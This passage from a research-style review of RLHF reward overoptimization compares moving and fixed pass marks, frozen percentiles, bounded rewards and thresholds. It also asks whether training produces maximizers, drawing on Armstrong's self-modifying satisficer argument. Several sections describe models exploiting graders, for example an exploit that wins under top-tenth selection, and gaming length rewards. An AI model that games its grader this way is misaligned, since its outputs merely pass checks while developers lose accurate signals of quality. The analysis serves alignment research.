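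The same effect can be useful. Geng and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks and trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which raised its average to 63.4. Training on a dataset made with much stronger models, with GPT-4o as the judge, gave an average of 63.0. The average rose to 59.3 even when the preferred answers came from a model that averaged only 45.8.

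Their explanation uses a simplified model, logistic regression, in which a student learns from two teachers. Both teachers may be worse than the student, but training on the difference between them cancels the mistakes they share, and what remains usually points toward the truth. The theorem guarantees improvement only for a suitable length of training. If training continues for too long, the student can start to learn the teachers' remaining errors.

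A larger score difference between the answers improved results up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, after which results levelled off. Training made the model worse on two datasets in which a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both kinds of answer became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid behavior better than its own. This fits the warning from Matrenok and colleagues, because the rejected answers lost their comparisons even though they would have passed any reasonable absolute standard for a model of that size.

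### A judge that stays fixed and a judge that learns

In the experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues kept the proxy judge fixed while they trained the policy against it. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the true reward with d(α − β log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. As with best-of-n, the curve rises, peaks and falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this pattern as almost universal with a fixed learned judge, though larger judges and more data weaken it.

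An obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a judge that learned from people's preferences.) The policy had 410 million parameters, the judge had 70 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion stood in for people. In each round, the researchers collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts, trained a new judge, and ran PPO with a very weak KL penalty.

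In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at large distances if the policy restarted from the original model each round. The judge's scores and the true scores also moved closer together. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained under every design.

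Keeping all earlier comparisons worked best, partly because it gave the judge up to four times as much data. But a judge trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first-round judge with the same amount of data, so fresh comparisons seem to help even without more data.

Restarting the policy also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Training with a better judge didn't easily reverse this, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to the loss of entropy. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

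*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can make a judge worse. The policy moves toward outputs that the judge overrates, and those outputs then dominate the judge's new training data. A judge too simple to represent people's real preferences may fit the new data but make errors elsewhere, which the policy exploits next. Ordinary training does not account for the policy's influence on the future judge.

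Their correction changes the score used to select outputs. If an output's score fell when the judge was last retrained, the judge had probably overrated it, so the correction lowers its score further. If the score rose, the correction raises it further.

In a ten-dimensional simulation, the ordinary policy first approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Collapse was more likely with a simpler judge. Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 steps. Excluding ties, the corrected version beat the ordinary one in 54.6 per cent of comparisons, or 63.2 per cent when the correction had access to the true preferences. In the first case, nearly half of all comparisons were ties.

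In the language model experiment, both versions retrained their judge, so the result can't show that retraining is worse than keeping the judge fixed. The simulation is also a harsh test, because its judge kept only the latest 50 samples, whereas the best design in Wolf and colleagues' experiments kept every comparison. On the present evidence, retraining seems worthwhile if the judge is large enough and keeps its older data.

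Retraining a judge corrects its scores for particular outputs, raising some and lowering others, so it doesn't in itself raise the standard. It can also shift the whole scale, since the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fix a zero point. A developer with a pass mark of 70 would therefore need to set the mark again after each retraining, for example by rescoring a fixed set of answers.

### Telling a moving standard from a faulty judge

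Suppose the judge's errors follow Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with true quality equal to d(1 − 0.2d). These constants are only for illustration. True quality then peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. If the curve also holds for exact selection of the top tenth, three rules give these results:

| Round | True quality, moving mark | True quality, mark fixed at the original top tenth | True quality, mark fixed at the original best millionth |
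|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 11 | −0.03 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

The curve turns down because the judge is faulty. With a perfect judge, none of the three columns would fall. A fixed mark set too high also takes the policy past the peak, as the last column shows, but this happens in one step and the outputs get no worse after that. With a moving mark, the policy passes the peak and continues until its outputs are worse than when it started.

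A moving standard can do harm even when the judge is accurate. It can concentrate the policy on one answer when several would do, and it can make the policy cycle among answers when preferences are cyclic (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). A stronger KL penalty, a fixed reference, or a rule that treats two good-enough answers as a tie limits both problems.

In a real system, a faulty judge and a moving standard leave different traces. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the reward model predicted win rates of 53.6 to 57.6 per cent for new versions, above the whole range that people gave. Version 12 got worse because training had overfitted the reward model. The warning sign was a wide disagreement between two reward models, one trained on internal conversations and the other on users' conversations. A faulty judge shows up as a gap like this between the judge used in training and another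 judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final model with human judgments that were not used in training. If all the judges agree and the answers are becoming more alike, the moving standard is the more likely cause.

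## Fixed pass marks, frozen comparisons and bounded rewards

To give training a stopping point, developers can compare outputs with those of a model that never changes, shrink the extra reward for outputs that are already very good, or stop rewarding a quality once it reaches a chosen level. Some of these designs bring the training pressure to zero, but others only weaken it, and group normalization can cancel that weakening.

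### Percentiles of a frozen model

The frozen percentile described earlier is the basis of quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), a method from Matrenok and colleagues. Before training, the developer scores a sample of the reference model's outputs for each prompt. An output's percentile F(y) is the share of sampled outputs that score no higher than it does, so F(y) can't exceed 1.

The goal is to maximize the average percentile minus β · KL. The policy that does this is

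π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(F(y)/β) / Z, with Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

With raw rewards, Z is very hard to calculate. Matrenok and colleagues estimate that a usable figure would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards were normally distributed and β were 0.1. Percentiles avoid this problem because those of the reference model's own outputs always fall evenly between 0 and 1. Each output therefore has a known target probability, and QRPO trains the policy to match it by minimizing

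(F(y) − β · log Z − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)))²

The loss reaches zero when the output hits its target and rises again if the policy overshoots. At the start of training, an update makes an output more likely only if its percentile exceeds β · log Z, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1. The formula for π* also shows where training should end:

| β | Reference outputs that training makes more likely at first | Largest possible increase in an output's probability | Average percentile at the target | KL from the reference model, in nats |
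|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Top 23% | 10 times | 90 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | Top 5% | 100 times | 99 | 3.61 |
| 0.001 | Top 1% | 1,000 times | 99.9 | 5.91 |

At β = 0.1, the limit is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. It doesn't loosen with further training, because the comparison set and the reference model stay fixed.

The limit would loosen quickly if the developer replaced the reference model with the current policy after each round and measured percentiles against that policy. Each round could then make the best outputs up to 10 times as probable, or up to 1,000 times after three rounds. If the developer replaced the reference model but kept the original percentiles, the limit after three rounds would be only 30 times, because three rounds at β would be equivalent to one round at β/3.

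Frozen percentiles also give little credit for improving an output that is already far above the reference average. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, moving an output from the average to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile by 34 points, while moving it from three standard deviations above to four raises it by 0.13 points.

With pass-or-fail grading, however, the method would teach the model least about the problems it most needs to learn, those the reference model rarely solves. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer has percentile 1 and a wrong one has percentile 1 − p, since it ties with all the other wrong answers. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(p/β). At β = 0.1, that is a factor of 148 for a problem the reference model solves half the time, but only 1.1 for one it solves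 once in a hundred attempts.

Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO on chat and on programming, where they graded each program by the share of tests it passed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a length-adjusted win rate of 18.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Training on one dataset raised it to 50.6 per cent with QRPO and 47.7 with DPO, and training on another raised it to 49.8 with QRPO and 39.4 with DPO. The two methods' results were much closer for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In programming, the Llama model's average test pass rate rose from 20.9 per cent to 32.7 with QRPO and 30.2 with DPO.

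DPO also used a frozen reference model, so these results don't compare frozen and moving standards. On the first chat dataset, QRPO needed only one reference output per prompt. A percentile based on a single output is either 0 or 1, so the grade recorded only whether an answer scored at least as well as that output.

Freezing the comparison set does not guarantee stable training either. The best chat results came with β = 0.0003, which allows a 3,300-fold increase in an output's probability. At such settings, training lowers the probability of most examples and relies on generalization to shift the model toward better ones. Matrenok and colleagues saw rapid improvement, then sharp deterioration. They also note that percentiles become less informative once the policy has improved far beyond the reference model. Their remedy is to update the reference model, which would let the pass mark rise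 again.

### Rewards that level off

A developer can get similar diminishing returns by passing the reward through a curve. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare several curves, including one from Zihao Wang and colleagues (2024):

log-sigmoid reward = log σ(r − c)

Here r is the raw reward and c is a high reference value for the prompt, set at the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference model's rewards. Fu and colleagues propose a different curve, called Preference as Reward (PAR):

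PAR reward = σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference answers

This is the judge's predicted chance, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that the new answer beats a reference answer. The table shows how much each curve rises for one more point of raw reward.

| Starting position | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points below the reference value | 1 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| At the reference value | 1 | 0.380 | 0.231 |
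| 2 points above | 1 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| 5 points above | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Well above the reference value, both curves are nearly flat, and further improvement adds almost no reward. Well below it, the log-sigmoid still rises almost as fast as the raw reward, so the model gains most by improving its worst answers. PAR has a floor as well as a ceiling, so it is also nearly flat well below the reference. Neither curve ever becomes completely flat, so a higher raw reward always earns slightly more. A hard ceiling such as min(r, 5), which Fu and colleagues also tried, gives no extra reward above 5.

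The main experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Another model then compared its answers with the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no change.

| Reward used in training | Values that set the scale | Win rate | Answer length (starting model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Standardized with the running mean and standard deviation | Moving | 0.03% | 3.5 |
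| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | Moving | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | Moving | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | Frozen | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| PAR | Frozen | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The model trained on the clipped reward collapsed. That reward is bounded at any given moment, but its bounds rise with the running mean, so the moving scale may have caused the collapse. However, the minimum–maximum version also has a moving scale and did almost as well as PAR, while the log-sigmoid version, which has a frozen reference value, did worse. The curves also differ in shape, so the experiment can't show how much the frozen values contributed.

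Part of the benefit may come from giving the KL penalty more weight relative to the reward. As noted earlier, an optimal policy's KL divergence is at most its gain in reward divided by β. PAR starts near 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so with the β of 0.005 used here, the divergence can't exceed about 100 nats. A raw reward with no ceiling has no such limit. In a separate test, lowering the reward ceiling reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate, much as strengthening the KL penalty did.

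An exploit can still win under a bounded reward if the penalty is weak. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 points above the reference value and an exploit scores 20. With PAR and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds against the honest answer by only 3.3, compared with e¹⁸⁰ for the raw reward. At β = 0.005, the factor under PAR is about 23 billion. The small reward difference should still slow the exploit's spread, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that PAR did little to raise the best win rate during training but kept the win rate high for longer. Developers therefore had more time to stop training.

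The results also depended on the model and the algorithm. On a second dataset, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model collapsed with the raw reward and stayed stable with PAR, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily with either. PAR made less difference under GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because GRPO has no critic that extreme rewards could destabilize.

Group normalization may be another reason. Four answers that score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference value get PAR rewards between 0.993 and 0.9997, but subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. PAR's curve makes the differences between the answers negligible, and normalization makes them large again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded rewards among the defences against exploitation, but a developer who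 combines them with GRPO should leave out the division by the standard deviation.

### Thresholds on separate rewards

Developers often combine several rewards, each of which may stop tracking quality at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, give each reward its own threshold. They first train on the rewards and watch an independent evaluation score to find the levels at which it peaks. They then train a model to reach those levels while staying as close as possible to the original:

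minimize KL(π, π₀), subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for each reward i

where vᵢ is the policy's average reward and θᵢ is the threshold. During training, the weight on each reward changes in proportion to θᵢ − vᵢ. It rises while the policy falls short and declines once the policy goes past the threshold.

With a threshold of 70, the first batch of ten answers, which averages 63.4, would increase the weight. The later batch, which averages 94.8, would reduce the weight and eventually make it negative. Training would then push the scores back down toward 70. A looser version requires only vᵢ ≥ θᵢ. Its weight can't fall below zero, so training stops rewarding further gains but doesn't reverse them.

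The threshold applies to the average score, unlike a pass mark for each answer. Five answers scoring 40 and five scoring 100 would exactly meet a threshold of 70, although half of them are poor.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with a dataset of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched that of a person's reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The evaluation score averaged other automatic measures of text quality and variety. Both constrained versions scored higher than ordinary PPO, and the exact-target version finished slightly ahead. It also held up better than PPO when training lasted three times as long.

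The more informative test changed only the thresholds. When the thresholds were 10 per cent too low, the score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they were 10 per cent too high, the model optimized the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the score suffered.

Finding the right thresholds requires some access to the true objective, such as occasional human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model, repeating the search several times and keeping the most cautious threshold. Another limitation is that the standard mathematical guarantee covers the average of the policies during training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this for thresholds that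 act as minimum requirements.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while a model writes, without further training. The method, SITAlign, takes its inspiration from Simon's work on satisficing. It maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and asks other rewards, such as harmlessness, only to reach a set level:

maximize the average of Q₁ − β₁ · KL, subject to the average of Qᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every other reward i

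Qᵢ estimates the reward of the finished answer if a particular token comes next, and bᵢ is the threshold. At each step, the program compares ten possible tokens and favours those with the best weighted total. A reward that comfortably meets its threshold gets a weight of zero.

The harmlessness threshold came from a test in which a reward model scored answers between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless. A developer might reasonably find this threshold too lenient, since up to a tenth of the passing answers could be harmful.

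On a safety dataset, SITAlign did better on helpfulness, by a margin of 22.3 per cent, but worse on harmlessness than a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. Raising the threshold made answers less helpful and, up to a point, slightly more harmless. SITAlign still maximizes the main reward and satisfices only on the secondary ones, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds reduce overoptimization.

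### Response length as a test case

Length is convenient for comparing standards because a program can count tokens exactly. Developers want shorter answers to cut computing costs, and many reward an answer for being shorter than others in its group. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi k1.5 with a reward of this kind. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the reward as depending on an answer's length relative to the shortest and longest in its group. The reward also favors shorter wrong answers, which could lead the model to write short answers just to collect it. An alternative that rewards brevity only in correct answers kept accuracy higher.

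The main argument for a relative standard is that hard problems need longer answers, so a fixed penalty would punish them too much. *ERR+* (2026) therefore measures each answer's length against its group:

length score = tanh(−γ · (length − group mean) / group standard deviation)

where γ controls the sensitivity. The score always lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero if all the lengths are equal.

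*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) makes the opposite choice, on the grounds that standardizing within groups hides the answers' actual lengths. Its length term is 1 + α / lengthᵞ, where α and γ are constants. Shortening a brief answer therefore earns more reward than shortening a long one by the same proportion, so the pressure to shorten is weaker on hard problems, whose answers tend to be longer.

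A third design sets a target. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to write as real users do and compares each reply's length with that of the real one. Differences within a tolerance band carry no penalty, and beyond the band the penalty grows with the difference, up to a cap.

Suppose three correct answers have 400, 500 and 600 tokens before training and half as many after. The table uses γ = 1 for the relative score, α = 100 and γ = 1 for the absolute bonus, and a band from 200 to 600 tokens.

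| Length reward | 400, 500 and 600 tokens | 200, 250 and 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the group | 0.84, 0, −0.84 | 0.84, 0, −0.84 |
| Absolute bonus for brevity | 1.25, 1.20, 1.17 | 1.50, 1.40, 1.33 |
| Fixed band | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The relative score is the same after the answers have halved in length, so it keeps rewarding shorter ones even though it is bounded. The absolute bonus also keeps rewarding shorter answers, growing as they shrink, and would reach 11 at ten tokens. Only the band has a point at which length no longer matters, so an absolute scale alone doesn't give training a stopping point.

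Relative length rewards can also become harsher as a model improves. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a report on two small language models built by one researcher, describes a length reward that penalized long correct answers once more than two thirds of a group was correct. Suppose wrong answers score 0, correct ones average 0.9, and one long correct answer scores 0.6. If a share p of the group is correct, the group's mean is 0.9p, which exceeds 0.6 when p is above two thirds. Above that share, the long correct answer has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

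Vollmer fixed this with a one-line clamp. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where, for example, 15 of 16 answers are correct. Its method sets the strength of the length penalty so that a correct answer of average length doesn't get a negative advantage.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) provides evidence that relative rewards shorten answers more than fixed limits do. On easy problems, a reward for being shorter than the group's other correct answers cut length substantially while nearly preserving accuracy, whereas a fixed limit on answer length cut it only marginally. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a relative standard, because a fixed limit has no effect on answers already below it, and a stricter one might have shortened them further. The researchers also applied their own stopping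 rule by picking the shortest-answering version of the model whose validation score had dropped by no more than one point.

Yu's length penalty provides a cleaner test. The penalty is fixed, and only division by the group's standard deviation makes it relative. Yu also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With the division, accuracy fell from about 52 per cent to zero within 30 steps, and answers shrank to one or two tokens. Without it, accuracy rose to 67.5 per cent and answers stayed at roughly 300 tokens. Only the division differed between these runs, so the relative scaling very probably caused the collapse, although Yu ran each version only once.

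### When a fixed mark is wrong, exploitable or too easy

The usefulness of a fixed mark depends on the level the developer chooses. The tests by Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that setting the mark 10 per cent too high or too low can matter, at least for a small model with two crude rewards. With a frozen percentile, the developer doesn't have to choose a number on the grader's scale, but the standard depends on the reference model. If nearly all of that model's answers to a legal question are wrong, an answer at the 90th percentile may be wrong too.

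A model can also reach a fixed mark by exploiting the grader, as the earlier collapse under rubric scores showed, but the mark limits how much the exploit gains. Suppose a model answers a problem honestly and correctly once in 100 attempts and uses an exploit once in 1,000, and both pass. If the developer keeps every passing answer, the resulting model is honest 91 per cent of the time and uses the exploit 9 per cent of the time, and further rounds don't change the proportions. If the developer instead keeps the top tenth of answers and the exploit scores highest, every output uses the exploit after three exact rounds.

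With the fixed mark, the damage is greatest on problems the model can't solve honestly, because the exploit is then the only way to pass. A stricter mark would make this worse if honest answers failed it and the exploit still passed. Better checks, such as a second grader that looks for the exploit, would help more.

The remaining objection is that a fixed pass mark stops useful learning once the model passes almost every problem, because nearly all its answers then earn the same reward. Developers can respond by adding harder problems or revising the rubric. In both cases, they change the standard from outside the training loop.

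Moskovitz and colleagues tried a version of this with their thresholds. During a single run, a search procedure chose a pair of thresholds, trained the model until it reached them, and then used the independent evaluation score to choose the next pair. This gave strong results in 256,000 training steps, far fewer than the fixed-threshold method needed once its preliminary runs are counted. The range of workable thresholds was fairly small, so the search may have had a lucky start. Unlike the percentile mark in Akimoto and Ollivier's theorem, these thresholds could fall as well as rise, because the evaluation score could show that raising a threshold had made the model worse.

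Adding harder problems doesn't change the pass mark on the old ones, so a model that always solves an old problem gets no further pressure to improve on it. Revising a rubric renews that pressure on the same prompts, because an answer that earned full marks last month may fail today. A person who revises the rubric can stop once they decide the answers are good enough. If a program rewrites it after every round based on differences among the policy's latest answers, the standard again depends on the policy's own outputs, as it does with a moving comparison set.

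## Whether a rising pass mark produces a model that maximizes

Knowing how a training loop grades outputs isn't enough to predict whether the trained model will stop once it reaches a target. To find out, someone has to give the model a target, let it get there, and watch what it does next.

### Telling a satisficer from a maximizer

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) distinguishes a satisficer, which behaves differently once it is within its acceptable range, from a maximizer, whose choices don't depend on whether it has reached a target. The agent in the paper's model tries neglected actions while no action it knows is good enough, then cautiously sticks with one that is.

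Suppose a user asks an agent to raise some score to 70 and gives it time to spare. Three kinds of agent would behave differently:

| Situation | Settles for enough | Maximizes the score | Always puts in the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 70 early | Stops | Keeps working | Stops after its usual amount of work |
| The user asks for 90 instead | Works until it reaches 90 | Works as before | Stops after its usual amount of work |
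| At 72, could gain 10 points at some cost to the user | Declines | Accepts | Depends on the effort left |
| At 85, the user asks for a score between 60 and 80 | Lowers the score | Leaves it or raises it | No clear prediction |

Stopping at 70 is weak evidence without the second test, because an agent that always works for an hour may happen to stop there. The improvement offered in the third test needs a downside, since a satisficer has no reason to refuse an improvement without one.

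The range test can mislead. If the user's instructions make any score above 80 worse, an agent that maximized what the user asked for would also lower a score that was above 80. An agent that kept raising the score would have a habit of raising numbers and be bad at maximizing what the user wants.

### How selection could favour always doing more

The argument that a rising mark trains maximizers has five steps:

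1. A model's answers come from a mixture of working habits, and some habits settle for less than others.
2. Habits that go further tend to score higher.
3. The mark rises as the model improves, so a habit that always settles at the same level eventually falls below it.
4. Training removes that habit and keeps the ones that go further.
5. After many rounds, the model has a general disposition to do more, however good the result already is.

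For example, suppose a model hands in its first acceptable draft half the time, and those answers score evenly between 70 and 90. The other half of the time it revises until it finds no further improvement, and those answers score evenly between 80 and 100. With exact retraining on the answers that pass, the revising habit spreads as follows:

| Rule | Share of answers from revising, after round 1 | After round 2 |
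|---|---|---|
| Fixed mark of 70 | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed mark of 85 | 75% | 75% |
| Fixed mark of 96.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Best 30 per cent of current answers (marks of 89, then 96.4) | 92% | 100% |

The moving mark and a fixed mark of 96.4 both eliminate the habit of settling. After two rounds the two rules have produced the same model because, as explained earlier, exact selection in several small steps equals one large selection. So if retraining were exact, a moving mark could make a model more of a maximizer only by making selection stricter. Any further effect would have to come from how real networks generalize from a long series of small updates.

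Steps 2 and 3 can also fail. Step 2 fails when extra work lowers the score. In those cases, a relative standard rewards stopping. Step 3 fails when the answers tie, as they do when a pass-or-fail grader passes them all.

Step 5 is the largest leap, because the winning habit may itself include a stopping rule. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2025) studies a time-limited search for strategies with uncertain rewards. It proves that the best satisfaction threshold is finite, though higher than the average reward, and that being too ambitious is worse on average than being too cautious. Simon's house seller gives a simple case. If three offers will arrive, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller can't return to an earlier one, the highest average price comes from taking the first offer if it is above 62.5 and the second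 if it is above 50. Relentless selection for high prices would therefore produce sellers who stop at a threshold. The tests above address a separate question, whether such a seller would also stop at a lower price that a client had called sufficient.

### Why a trained model might still settle

One counterargument is that the model never sees the pass mark. In rejection sampling and group-relative training, a program calculates the mark after the model has finished writing, and training then only changes the model's weights, so the model can't compare its draft with the mark. This makes the model less likely to learn to pursue the mark itself, but it can still learn a habit of doing more, just as a breeder's horses can get faster without knowing the selection rule. The argument is also weaker for models that receive their grade as an input label, and for models that can infer from general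 knowledge how developers are likely to grade them.

Another counterargument, well known among alignment researchers, is that reward shapes an agent's habits without becoming its goal. Suppose a model earns reward for fixing bugs. Each update strengthens whatever computation led to the fix, such as checking whether a loop runs once too often. Training would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the model already had them and acted on them. Selecting for a result doesn't generally produce agents that pursue it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many children as possible.

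This argument is a good reason not to assume that a trained model wants reward, but it doesn't show that the model will stop at a good enough result. A model could care nothing about reward and still keep trying to make a program cleaner, however clean it already is. The argument is strongest for methods that simply reinforce past behavior, and weaker for systems that search ahead for high-scoring outcomes, as many chess programs do. Language models complicate it further because they learn about reinforcement learning from text before their own begins, so thoughts about reward may be present early enough for training to reinforce them. And when training covers many unrelated tasks, reward is one of the few things the successful attempts have in common.

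Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue more generally that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee that a trained model deviates from its specified objective. If so, nobody can infer a model's aims from its grading rule, whether the rule is relative or absolute. They don't find this reassuring, since they also argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become dangerous.

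A third counterargument applies to models that take a grade as an instruction. Marks argued against Gwern that such a model learns to imitate outputs that earned the requested grade, not to exceed them. One weakness of this argument is that the label's meaning drifts from round to round. Another is that if the recorded outputs came from an agent that never settled for a good-enough result, a faithful imitator would copy that behavior.

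### Satisficers that rewrite themselves

Even a perfect satisficer might not stay one. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If the agent values paperclips and its level is 9, it is content when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. Armstrong's argument rests on an inequality, where U is utility and E its expected value:

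E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)

A satisficer can't do better on average than a maximizer, because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer that can rewrite itself could therefore find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to reach its target level of utility.

A commenter supplied a case where a satisficer can reach its level only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, whose level is 9, plays a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses those, she is offered 10. As a satisficer she would have to accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5, which is below her level. Holding out for the 10, as a maximizer would, raises her expectation to ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9, so she rewrites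 herself as a maximizer before the toss.

The result depends on how one defines a satisficer. Another commenter suggested capping the number of paperclips that count, so that the agent cares about the expected value of min(paperclips, 9). Sally then expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself, so she gains nothing by doing it. Armstrong's agent would also be content with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, and the cap prevents this. A third version of the agent, which gets utility only while the expected number is between 8 and 11, would have a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer.

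Armstrong replied that such agents are already maximizers, with bounded utility functions. That is true, but a maximizer of a capped quantity gains nothing from filling the universe with paperclips. It still has a reason to keep making sure that it has nine, and Armstrong's post mentions the danger of an agent that counts its paperclips obsessively. Commenters also noted that if a satisficer built a maximizer, a possibility MIRI raised, the maximizer might continue after the satisficer had met its goal.

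The title is stronger than the argument supports for most situations. An agent that can reach its level in several ways is indifferent between them, so becoming a maximizer is only one acceptable option unless the others fall short. More importantly for training, the argument doesn't depend on how the agent became a satisficer, so if it works, it applies equally to one trained on fixed marks and one trained on moving marks. It is therefore a reason to doubt that an absolute standard makes a model safe, but it isn't evidence that a relative standard makes a model dangerous.

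### Aspiration levels that rise

Economists have studied agents whose own idea of "enough" moves. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) analyses a simple rule for choosing repeatedly among actions that succeed with unknown probabilities. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest value of

n · (E − R)

where n is how often it has tried the action, E is the action's success rate so far, and R is the aspiration level. An untried action has a value of zero.

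Take two actions that succeed 60 and 80 per cent of the time, and an agent that has tried only the worse one, with six successes in ten attempts. Its next move depends on R:

| Aspiration level R | Value of the worse action after ten tries | What the agent does in the long run | Long-run success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | Stays with the worse action | 60% |
| 0.7 | −1 | Switches to the better action and stays | 80% |
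| 0.9 | −3 | Keeps alternating, with the better action three times in four | 75% |

At a pass mark of 0.5, the agent is a satisficer in the ordinary sense. At 0.7, only the better action is good enough, so satisficing and maximizing lead to the same choice. At 0.9, neither action is good enough, which makes the agent somewhat less successful.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, show that an agent can reach the best option without knowing the right level in advance. Their agent faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Its aspiration level is "realistic" because it nearly always moves to an average of its previous value and the best average payout so far. The level is also "ambitious" because the agent sets it somewhat above that best average infinitely often. In the long run, the agent is certain to choose only machines with the highest expected utility.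 A 1993 version of the paper also considers an agent that is ambitious only at the start. A high enough initial level then makes the same result as probable as one likes, but not certain.

Ambition leaves the agent dissatisfied with every machine it knows, so it tries others. Realism then lowers the aspiration level so that the agent can use the best machine nearly all the time. A percentile mark lacks realism because it never falls under exact selection. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), by contrast, a manager's aspiration level can fall so far after a run of bad results that a further decline becomes acceptable.

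The convergence result also needs the options to be separate. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* shows that the result fails in general when experience with one act affects how the agent judges similar acts. When the similarity function is concave, the agent ends up choosing only acts at the extremes of the available range, which need not be the best ones. A language model's possible answers resemble each other in many ways, so learning across similar acts seems closer to real training than learning among unrelated options.

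In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the aspiration level belongs to the agent that chooses, but in training it belongs to the developer's program, which keeps some outputs and discards others. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a rising pass mark turns the model into a maximizer. The training loop as a whole resembles their agent, and the trained model resembles the slot machine that the agent ends up playing, which can pay out well without having an aspiration level. The theory would apply to the model itself only if the model had learned to raise its own standard while working on a task.

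### Quantities that should stay near a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small and now old language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks that call for balance. They ran ten trials of 100 steps for each task. At every step the model saw the current quantities and its latest reward, then chose how much to add or consume. In some tasks it had to keep one or two quantities near a target despite random fluctuations, and its reward fell if a quantity was too high or too low.

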